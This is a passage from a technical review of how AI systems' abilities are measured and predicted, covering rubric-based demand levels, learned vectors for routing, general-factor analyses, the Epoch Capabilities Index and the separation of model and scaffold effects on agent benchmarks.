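Under every rule except the strict minimum, adding an easy demand to a task can raise the predicted chance of success, even though the task now requires more. If the task demanded only planning, the chance would be 27% under every rule. Adding an easy language demand raises it to 62% with the average and to 41% with a temperature of 1. This makes sense if good language skills help with planning, but not if the task simply has an extra easy part.

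### Tests on synthetic agents

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real system, so Prunty and colleagues tested the estimation on 20 synthetic agents with preset abilities. They simulated the agents' answers and checked how well the estimates matched the preset values.

| Temperature | Mean correlation over the eight abilities | Correlation for the worst-recovered ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.79 | 0.61 |
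| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Prunty and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 because it gave the best result for the worst-recovered ability. This test shows which rule makes abilities easiest to estimate, but it can't show which rule real systems follow, because the synthetic agents always followed the same rule used to analyse them. The researchers acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

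The simulation also showed a problem in comparing systems. If every ability of a system goes up by 1 and its intercept goes down by 1, all predictions stay the same. When each agent had its own intercept, the method recovered the relative strengths within each profile well (a correlation of 0.92) but barely recovered the agents' overall levels (0.12). With one intercept for all agents, the correlation for overall levels rose to 0.98.

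Prunty and colleagues therefore use a shared intercept for real systems. The synthetic agents did share one, but nobody has shown that real systems do. With a shared intercept, adding a system to the analysis could also change the estimates for the others. ADeLe avoids this by analysing one model's results at a time.

### Six systems and the employees' weights

The researchers profiled three Google Gemini models and three OpenAI models. All six profiles had a similar shape, with high estimates for semantic memory, social cognition and language and low ones for planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. The systems differed most in planning and in integrating information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, and the next best system, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37.

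Comparing two systems on one ability is safer than comparing two abilities of one system, because level 4 on one rubric isn't necessarily equivalent to level 4 on another, as Prunty and colleagues state. They conclude that current systems are strong in semantic memory, where the average estimate was 5.6, and weak in object permanence, where it was 0.3. Part of that difference could come from how they wrote the rubrics. The semantic memory estimate is also higher than the level of any item in the battery, since none reached level 5.

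To match systems with jobs, the pipeline averages these estimates, weighted by the employees' points. If planning and language matter equally for an activity, a system with 1 for planning and 4 for language gets a suitability score of 2.5, and so does a system with 2.5 for both. The first system will probably fail a task that demands level 2 planning, but its score doesn't show this.

Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to choose systems for a trial, not as probabilities of success. Rating samples of real work with the same rubrics would solve this problem, but no suitable collection of tasks exists for most jobs.

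### Can a language model rate tests for language models?

Using a language model to rate the tests that language models take is somewhat circular. In ADeLe, GPT-4o rated the items, helped to filter and grade them, and was one of the 15 models tested. If it rated items as demanding because they were hard for it, the scales would partly measure difficulty for GPT-4o.

Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies a rubric, which contains human judgement, and that earlier research found good agreement between such raters and human experts. Zhou and colleagues add that there are no correct levels to check the ratings against, so a rubric should also be judged by how well it predicts success.

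One result suggests that GPT-4o's ratings did not simply reflect how difficult the tasks were for GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, which such a bias would explain, but it was also the most predictable when using the two predictors that never used its ratings.

These replies are weaker against blind spots that language models share. If every model overlooks the same trap in a question, the model rating the question will give it a low level and the tested models will fail it. Their ability will then look too low, and averaging the ratings of two models won't help. The best protection is comparison with human raters, which for ADeLe covers 50 items per scale.

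### Correlated demands, text-only tests and bare models

ADeLe's third step removes items that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured, but it keeps items where the two demands are equal. If most items that demand level 4 logic also demand level 4 knowledge of mathematics, a model that reasons well but knows little mathematics will fail many of them, which will lower its estimated logical ability. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on such correlations in the battery. The estimated ability therefore depends partly on the choice of test items, although repeating the hardest ones does not change it.

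Merging correlated demands, as Prunty and colleagues do, makes the estimates more stable but loses detail. When they apply the employees' weights, every capability in a merged group receives the same estimate, so the profile can't show that a system is good at one and bad at another.

Both batteries consist mostly or entirely of text. Prunty and colleagues note that theirs contains too little visual perception, long-term planning and interactive tool use, and that systems look weakest in some of these areas. They consider this a limitation of today's benchmarks, not of the method, and Zhou and colleagues likewise invite others to add scales for images and robotics. That seems right in principle, but for now neither profile can show whether the office agent will find a button on a screen or whether the warehouse robot can grip a box.

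The profiles also describe bare models. Prunty and colleagues note that a scaffold can make up for a model's weakness. For example, background software can keep track of objects for a model with poor object permanence, and clear tool descriptions make it easier for a model to see which actions are possible. A low score for object permanence may therefore matter little in a finished agent. To profile the agent itself, a tester would have to run the whole system on the rated items.

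### Adding propensities

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extend the method from abilities to propensities, where both too much and too little can cause failure. Their rubrics run from −3 to +3, and GPT-4.1 gives each task a lower and an upper limit. For example, a system that may prefer red has to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly, so the acceptable range is wider.

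The researchers tested four propensities: preference for a colour, attitude to risk, extraversion, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They used prompts to push 12 models towards different levels of each, then estimated each model's propensity from its choices. In most cases the estimates followed the prompts closely, with correlations of at least 0.9. The exceptions included a model whose measured introversion hardly changed with the prompts (0.12).

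One study added propensity ratings to ADeLe's 18 demand levels to test whether they improve prediction. The first test used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer, so a readiness to answer anyway should matter. Adding the rating for that propensity raised the average AUROC by just under 0.02.

They then used six benchmarks from the ADeLe battery that were not designed to test propensities. When the predictor had already seen items from the same benchmarks, the ratings made no significant difference to AUROC (+0.0015). On benchmarks it had not seen, the ratings raised AUROC by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. This improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0068), but the test treats the models as independent even though they all answered the same questions.

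The gain is therefore small and appears mainly on unfamiliar benchmarks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, where an agent has more choices, but they have not yet tested this.

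## Vectors and single scores learned from test results

Demand levels require a written rubric for each ability and a rater who applies it to every task. Statistical methods can work without either. They start from a table with a row for each AI system, a column for each task, and a success or failure in each cell where the system has been tested on the task. A program uses these results to compute a vector or a single number for each system and each task, and then predicts the results for the empty cells. The drawback is that nobody has defined what the numbers mean.

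### Filling in a table of results

Suppose a firm runs three office agents on four expense claims but never gives claim 2 to agent C. The results and vectors below are invented.

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Agent's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure | (2, −1) |
| Agent B | Failure | Failure | Success | Success | (−1, 2) |
| Agent C | Success | ? | Failure | Failure | (1, −1) |
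| Claim's vector | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | |

Matrix factorisation is one way to find such vectors. To predict a cell, the program multiplies the matching coordinates of the agent's vector and the claim's vector and adds the products. For agent C and claim 2, this gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The logistic function from the item response model turns this result into a chance of success, 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. The prediction makes sense because agent C had the same results as agent A on the other three claims, and agent A succeeded on claim 2.

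The program starts with random vectors and adjusts them until the totals are positive for known successes and negative for known failures. This is easy here because the vectors have 14 coordinates in total and the table has only 11 known results, so almost any pattern of results would fit. The method becomes informative when the table has far more known results than the vectors have coordinates, because the vectors can then fit only patterns that recur across many systems and tasks.

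### EmbedLLM

*EmbedLLM* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 112 open language models and 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks, a table of about four million cells. Some of the models were general-purpose and others specialised in code, medicine or physics. The paper tested the models alone, not agents.

Ordinary factorisation can't predict results for a new question, because a question without results has no vector. EmbedLLM solves this by computing the question's vector from its text. An encoder turns the text into 768 numbers, and a learned layer maps these into the same space as the models' vectors. EmbedLLM then multiplies the question's vector by a model's vector, coordinate by coordinate, and a final layer weights the products and turns them into that model's chance of success. Training adjusts the models' vectors and both layers together.

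EmbedLLM correctly predicted 74.1% of models' successes and failures on questions held back from training, compared with 71.5% for a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up how a model did on the most similar questions. EmbedLLM's accuracy rose from 64.4% with 1,000 training questions to 73.3% with 5,000, but the next 24,000 questions added less than one percentage point.

These figures may be slightly too high. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) removed about 3,000 questions from the dataset because they were duplicates or differed only in the order of the answer options. Zhuang and colleagues split the questions at random, so some test questions probably had near-copies in the training data. Near-copies should help a nearest-neighbour method at least as much as EmbedLLM, so EmbedLLM's lead is probably real.

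A router, a program that chooses a model for each question, can use the same predictions. EmbedLLM's router picks the model with the highest predicted chance of success. It did better than always using the model with the best overall average, but within each benchmark it only came close to that benchmark's best model. A rule that recognises the type of question and looks up the best model for that type might therefore do about as well.

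### Unseen questions and unseen systems

Predicting results on a new benchmark is harder than predicting results on new questions from a familiar one. Zhuang and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, computed the models' vectors from the other nine, and used them to predict each model's average score on the missing one. They did this for 100 random splits of the models into training and test groups, and counted how often the predicted ranking had a statistically significant correlation with the real one.

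For seven benchmarks, it did so at least 93 times out of 100. For the other three, the counts were 10 for GPQA (hard science questions), 6 for ASDiv (arithmetic problems) and 3 for SocialQA (social situations). A 5% significance threshold would produce about five such results by chance, so the vectors contained almost no usable information about these benchmarks. For GPQA, training on other benchmarks even made the predictions worse. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that success on easier questions does little to predict success on very hard ones. Nearly all the models did badly on SocialQA, which left few differences to predict. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the predictors that read a question's text also lost accuracy on new benchmarks.

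EmbedLLM has more trouble with a new model than with a new question, because it can use the question's text. It learns each model's vector from that model's test results, so adding a model means training again. Later methods try to avoid retraining. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) represents a model by a correctness vector, which records the model's successes and failures on a set of prompts. Computing this vector for a new model doesn't change the other models' vectors.

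*LLM DNA* (2025) and *ABLE* (2026) also compute each model's vector separately, without using the routing data. Both replaced EmbedLLM's learned vectors with their own and found that routing improved, though only slightly for ABLE, whose router picked a model that answered correctly 67.6% of the time. Using reusable vectors therefore didn't reduce accuracy in these comparisons. However, the routers were tested on new questions with the same models, so the results don't measure how well a router would handle a newly released model.

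According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), ICL-Router represents a model by "in-context" vectors derived from only a small set of questions and the model's results on them. *IRT-Router* (2025) instead uses the item response model with a discrimination parameter for each question. The survey describes a warm-up step that lets a router of this kind handle a new question by drawing on questions with similar meanings.

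To produce a vector for a new system with any of these methods, someone has to run the system, or at least examine the model inside it. Until then, a client has only the description in the provider's agent card.

### Routing with simple text patterns

The vectors for questions may be more elaborate than routing requires. *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 128 regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. They match details such as punctuation, capital letters and formal notation. A language model wrote the patterns using descriptions of another model's internal features, but the finished router uses no language model to read the question. The table shows how often each router picked a model that answered correctly, averaged over four datasets.

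| How the router represents a question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No router: always the best single model | 73.50% |
| Best encoder trained to compare texts | 75.09% |
| Word and letter-sequence frequencies (TF-IDF) | 75.70% |
| 32 regular expressions | 76.06% |
| Best neural encoder overall (Llama-3.1-8B) | 76.41% |
| 128 regular expressions | 76.43% |

The patterns matched the best encoder, and counting words and letter sequences achieved about three quarters of the same gain. Larger encoders barely helped, even when Lu and colleagues increased their size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The patterns did not depend on exact wording, since accuracy fell only to 75.62% when the researchers misspelled or rephrased the questions.

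These results suggest that a router mainly has to recognise the kind of question, which is often clear from its wording. The router still needed test results, in the form of a table of successes and failures, to learn which model does well on which kind of question. The questions were also short compared with an agent's work, where the wording of a request may not show how hard the task is. "File this hotel receipt" reads the same whether the accounts program is simple or easy to make mistakes in.

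### Why the axes have no fixed meaning

The coordinates of a learned vector can't be read as separate abilities, such as coding and language, because different coordinates can produce the same predictions. Suppose a system has the vector (1, 2) and a task has (3, 1), so the sum of the products is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If we double the first coordinate of every system and halve the second, and do the reverse to every task, these vectors become (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), and the sum is still 5.

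| | Original axes | Changed axes |
|---|---|---|
| First system | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Second system | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) |
| Task | (3, 1) | (1.5, 2) |
| First system × task | 5 | 5 |
| Second system × task | 7 | 7 |
| Cosine similarity of the two systems | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Every prediction stays the same, so test results can't determine which set of vectors is right. Yet the two systems look much more alike after the change. Besides stretching the axes, we can rotate them or mix the coordinates in any other reversible way without changing the predictions, as long as we change the tasks' vectors to match. A coordinate that seemed to stand for coding could then become a blend of coding and arithmetic.

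This affects any use of the vectors to judge how similar two systems are. Zhuang and colleagues checked their vectors by measuring distances between models. For all six labels they tried, including "coding" and "7B" (a model size), models with the same label were closer together on average than models with different labels. This is reassuring, but another set of vectors that makes identical predictions could give different distances. Vectors from two separately trained tables, like those from two text encoders, can't be compared without a translation.

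It is safer to compare two systems by their predicted probabilities of success on an agreed list of tasks, because these don't depend on the choice of axes. Correctness vectors have the same advantage, since each coordinate refers to known prompts.

### The general factor in test scores

A single score per system has no axes to mix, so only its zero and unit are arbitrary. One number can represent a system well if systems that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it.

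Researchers look for such a factor with principal component analysis or related methods. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test takers. This sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% among 19 language models on five benchmarks, with nearly equal weights on all five. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor in the results of a public leaderboard.

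Some analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the first component accounted for only about half the variation in a broader set of recent benchmarks. It also reports a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on this component if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

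The benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component include OSWorld and OSUniverse, which test whether a system can use a computer through its screen, as the office agent does. A single score may therefore describe how well a model answers written questions better than it describes how well the model works as an office agent.

### A common ability or a product of sampling?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

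The history of language models offers some support for the deep explanation, because models trained simply to predict web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. But Krakauer points out that today's models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that developers know the benchmarks and optimise for them. Either could make scores rise together without a common ability. Epoch AI considers its second component weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's concentration on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

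The choice of models can also create a general factor. For example, one old model might score 10% on a coding test and 20% on a medical test, while another scores 20% on coding and 10% on medicine. One new model might score 80% on coding and 90% on medicine, while another scores 90% on coding and 80% on medicine. Within each generation, the model with the higher coding score has the lower medical score. Across all four models, however, the correlation between the tests is 0.96, because the new models are better at both.

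Real data have this problem too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate more strongly. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to much stronger reasoning models. When he analysed shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% from September 2024 onwards. This could mean that models have become more specialised, but the last period contains only four models, which is too few to confirm this.

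The choice of tests has a similar effect. Scores on ten benchmarks of written questions will correlate more strongly with one another than scores on a mixture of written questions, screen tasks and box lifting. The general factor is therefore good evidence that one number summarises how current language models do on current benchmarks, but weak evidence that a single ability lies behind the scores. This matters to a buyer considering a specialised agent, because if abilities are largely separate, the agent's average score will be a poor guide to how well it does the job it was built for.

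### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number based on whatever benchmark results exist for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the item response model with a discrimination parameter, the slope α. C is the model's capability, and D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark instead of a single task.

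The formula makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one. Model B scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, and model C scores 88% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Model A scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 0.
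2. Model B scored 88% on it, which requires a gap of 2, so its capability is 2.
3. Model B scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2.
4. Model C scored 88% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 4.

Model C should therefore score about 98% on the easy benchmark, which it never took. Psychometricians call this linking, and here it depends entirely on model B. If B had trained on the hard benchmark's questions, the estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and of C's capability would both be too low.

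Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table was empty. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's published index instead fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

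In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The Bayesian approach also lets Epoch AI estimate the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable is 72% when compared with Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% when compared with Claude Fable 5.1. The same newsletter reports a new record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169.

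### How much the index depends on its data and assumptions

The index predicts benchmark scores fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' analysis, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also did well on an outside measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. A straight-line fit from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. These results don't cover success on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

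Equal differences on the scale are harder to interpret. Epoch AI considers the index linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do with IQ. Some psychometricians make the same objection to item response models in general. The link to time horizons gives the steps some meaning outside the model, but only for the kinds of task used to measure time horizons.

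The treatment of perfect scores is a technical assumption that can matter a lot. In the formula, a model scores 100% only if its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by an infinite amount, so the analyst has to replace 100% with a lower score. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between capability and difficulty, and a score of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. Tim H (2026) drew attention to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon after the Bayesian version appeared.

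A model's index score can also change because of new results for other models, since Epoch AI fits them all together. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and the November newsletter gave it 169. The three-point difference is larger than Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in the earlier analysis. If both scores shift together, the models keep their order, but a buyer shouldn't compare scores from different editions of the index. The scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new questions. Some of the benchmark scores come from outside sources that ran different models in different scaffolds.

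Separate scores for different fields recover some of the detail that a single number loses. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If the benchmarks resemble its work, a firm that used the overall ranking to choose a model for a coding agent would have picked the weaker one for the job.

The index also leaves some systems out. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a general score, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The warehouse robot can't take a written mathematics test, however well it picks goods, so its row in the table would be empty, and data about language models couldn't fill it.

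## Separating the model's ability from the scaffold's

Epoch AI's index gives each model one number, although some of the underlying results come from models running in different scaffolds. A firm that runs a model in its own scaffold will get only the model's contribution to such a score. Researchers can estimate that contribution only if the same models also run in other scaffolds.

### Why one score per agent is not enough

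Suppose an agent's ability is the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect, both in logits. An agent with an ability of 2.0 could have a model effect of 1.5 and a scaffold effect of 0.5, or the other way round. Scores for more agents don't help separate the two effects if each agent has its own model and scaffold, because every new score adds two unknowns.

Agents that share parts do help. In this invented example, a tester has measured three of the four possible agents:

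| Ability (logits) | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 1.0 | ? |

With model A, scaffold Y is 0.8 worse than scaffold X. If the effects of model and scaffold add up, Y should also be 0.8 worse with model B, which would give that agent an ability of 0.2. If the tester runs the agent and finds 0.9, the prediction is off by 0.7. Statisticians call this difference an interaction.

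Even a complete table gives only differences, because the zero point of each effect is arbitrary, like that of the ability scale. A tester can measure how much better one scaffold is than another, but not how much a scaffold contributes in absolute terms.

### Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put this sum into the item response model, where the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

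gap = model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty

They wanted to combine results from several coding benchmarks. The same agent rarely appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or scaffold often does, which links the leaderboards. To test the formula, they hid the results of agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other agents, and predicted them. The AUROC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task reached 0.852 and 0.839.

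Ge and colleagues conclude that the model's and scaffold's abilities add up without interacting, though they warn that this may change as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. Their results are also compatible with modest interactions, because a high AUROC depends heavily on knowing which tasks are hard. An ability estimate half a logit too high raises all of an agent's predictions without changing their order, so it may lower the AUROC only slightly.

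### Adding an effect for each pair

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, adds a third term:

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

The pair effect is whatever the first two terms leave unexplained. Setting it to zero for every pair gives the model of Ge and colleagues, so a statistical test can show whether that simpler model is adequate. Bulut assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution around zero and estimates its variance. The shares below are each variance divided by the total. The ranges in brackets are bootstrap intervals, which show how much an estimate changes when the analysis is repeated on simulated data.

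| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds contain only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, we can estimate only the sum of their effects from the data, and how that sum is split depends on the assumed distributions. For the second row, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model had only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, until none remained. This left only ten models and ten scaffolds, which is why the intervals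 are so wide.

The model's share is higher in the second row partly because of better separation, but also because the 35 runs seem to include a wider spread of strong and weak agents. The model variance tripled from 1.66 to 5.11 and the total variance doubled, while the scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share in the second row would have been 30% instead of 14%. A scaffold's share therefore depends heavily on which models are compared.

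### A prediction for an untested pair

Suppose a firm wants to combine a model with an effect of 1.2 and a scaffold with an effect of 0.4. Nobody has tried them together, so the best guess for the pair effect is zero. On a task of difficulty 1.0, the gap is 1.2 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 0.6, which gives a 65% chance of success. Bulut found that pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.54 logits across all SWE-bench runs.

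| Pair effect | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −0.54 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 65% |
| +0.54 | 1.14 | 76% |

About two thirds of pairs should fall between the first and last rows. A range covering 95% of pairs runs from 39% to 84%, and errors in the model and scaffold effects would widen it further.

Predictions of an agent's overall success rate are more useful. Bulut hid 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold each appeared in other runs, but never together, and predicted their success rates with an average error of 7.4 percentage points. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so information about the scaffold didn't improve the prediction. On Terminal-Bench it helped a little, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1. When only the model or only the scaffold appeared in other runs, the error was about 11 points on both benchmarks.

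### Scaffold rankings that reverse

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, audited the SWE-bench leaderboard as it stood in July 2026 and found large differences in score between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The leaderboard's top thirty entries span only 8.8 points.

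Which scaffold did better also depended on the model. The software company EPAM's agent solved more tasks than the scaffold Agentless when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fewer when both used GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues tested nine combinations of two models and two scaffolds and found a statistically significant interaction between model and scaffold in six. They conclude that no fixed correction for the scaffold can recover a ranking of the models from these entries.

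These findings are compatible with a pair share of only 5%. Bulut's test also clearly rejects the purely additive model on both benchmarks, but with 500 tasks per run, even a modest interaction is easy to detect. Shares of variance understate small effects, because variance is based on squared differences. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, the model variance is 16 times the pair variance, but a typical model effect is only four times as large as a typical pair effect. A pair effect of 0.54 raises the chance of success on a task from 50% to 63%.

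The 30-point range is also unsurprising, because it compares the best scaffold with the worst. Given the scaffold and pair variances in Bulut's crossed runs, the best and worst of nine scaffolds for the same model would typically differ by about 3 logits, enough to raise the chance of success on a task from 18% to 82%.

Scaffold rankings change more easily than model rankings, because differences between scaffolds are not much larger than the pair effects, while differences between models are. When Bulut compared pairs of models in the same two scaffolds, the models' order reversed in only 2 of 15 cases, and the gaps were small in both. The best scaffold may therefore depend on the model, even if the better model usually stays ahead when the scaffold changes.

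Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive model to 20 model–scaffold combinations, and it accounted for 98.9% of the variation in their scores. This is only weak support for Ge and colleagues, because the fit estimates 16 quantities from 20 scores and would match the scores closely even if there were sizeable interactions.

### What the pair effect contains

A pair effect can reflect a real interaction, such as a scaffold whose tool format suits one family of models. It can also reflect differences that the model and scaffold names don't show. EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and the agent solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The names were the same each time, but the scaffold's version, prompts or number of attempts may have changed. Chance also adds variation when each pair has only one run.

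Leaderboard data can't show what caused a difference in scores between two scaffolds, because developers choose models and scaffolds together. A team with skilled engineers may build a good scaffold and also get early access to a good model. Bulut therefore describes the estimates as associations, as do Liu and colleagues.

### Experiments that cross models and scaffolds

Researchers can avoid this problem by running every model in every scaffold themselves. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues did this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), using a framework called Corral. They tested three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as identifying ions in a solution or operating a microscope, and collected more than 25,000 runs. In the statistical model they built to predict success, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained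 variation.

In their abstract, Ríos-García and colleagues attribute another 41.4% to the underlying model. This is specifically the share for reasoning ability, which they estimated separately from each model's answers to diagnostic questions. The low figure for scaffolds is unsurprising, because the two scaffolds differ mainly in how the model expresses its actions. One has the model write its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and the other uses a structured format for the calls. The three models, by contrast, ranged from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

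*MedicalHarness* compares scaffolds that differ much more, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It ran five open models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks and repeated every combination three times. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. With only one run per combination, run-to-run variation could not have been separated from the interaction.

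The study also shows how a scaffold can change a score. In two of the four task groups, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent gave any answer, by as much as 54 percentage points. On questions the agent answered in all five scaffolds, the scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low score in one scaffold may therefore mean the agent ran out of time rather than that the model lacked the medical knowledge.

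When the models are similar, the scaffold can matter more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* tested three closely matched models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Changing the scaffold affected the score more than changing the model within a scaffold, which moved it by only 2.5 to 5 points. On *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 to a different scaffold raised its score by 11 points, whereas changing the model within a scaffold made a difference of 5 to 6. A buyer who has already narrowed the choice to a few leading models should therefore pay more attention to scaffolds than Bulut's 81% suggests.

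### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton University, records both the model and the scaffold for each result. Such records were rare when HAL started. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that only two of its nine benchmarks then had results for at least four of its nine models in the same scaffold.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 HAL runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It estimated the reliability of each benchmark's rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking would stay the same under new test conditions of the same kind. Rankings of complete agents scored 0.935 to 0.994, so new tasks would hardly change the order. Rankings of models, which should also hold in other scaffolds, scored only 0.148 to 0.841.

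The formula for ranking models on one benchmark shows why more tasks may not help:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + P/s + R/(t × s))

Adding tasks to a benchmark averages out the variation from models being better at some tasks than at others, but not the variation from models working better with some scaffolds than with others. Suppose the scaffold-related variance is half the variance between models. With one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Using five scaffolds divides the scaffold-related variance by five, which raises the limit to 1/1.1, or 0.91. In the HAL data, infinitely many tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

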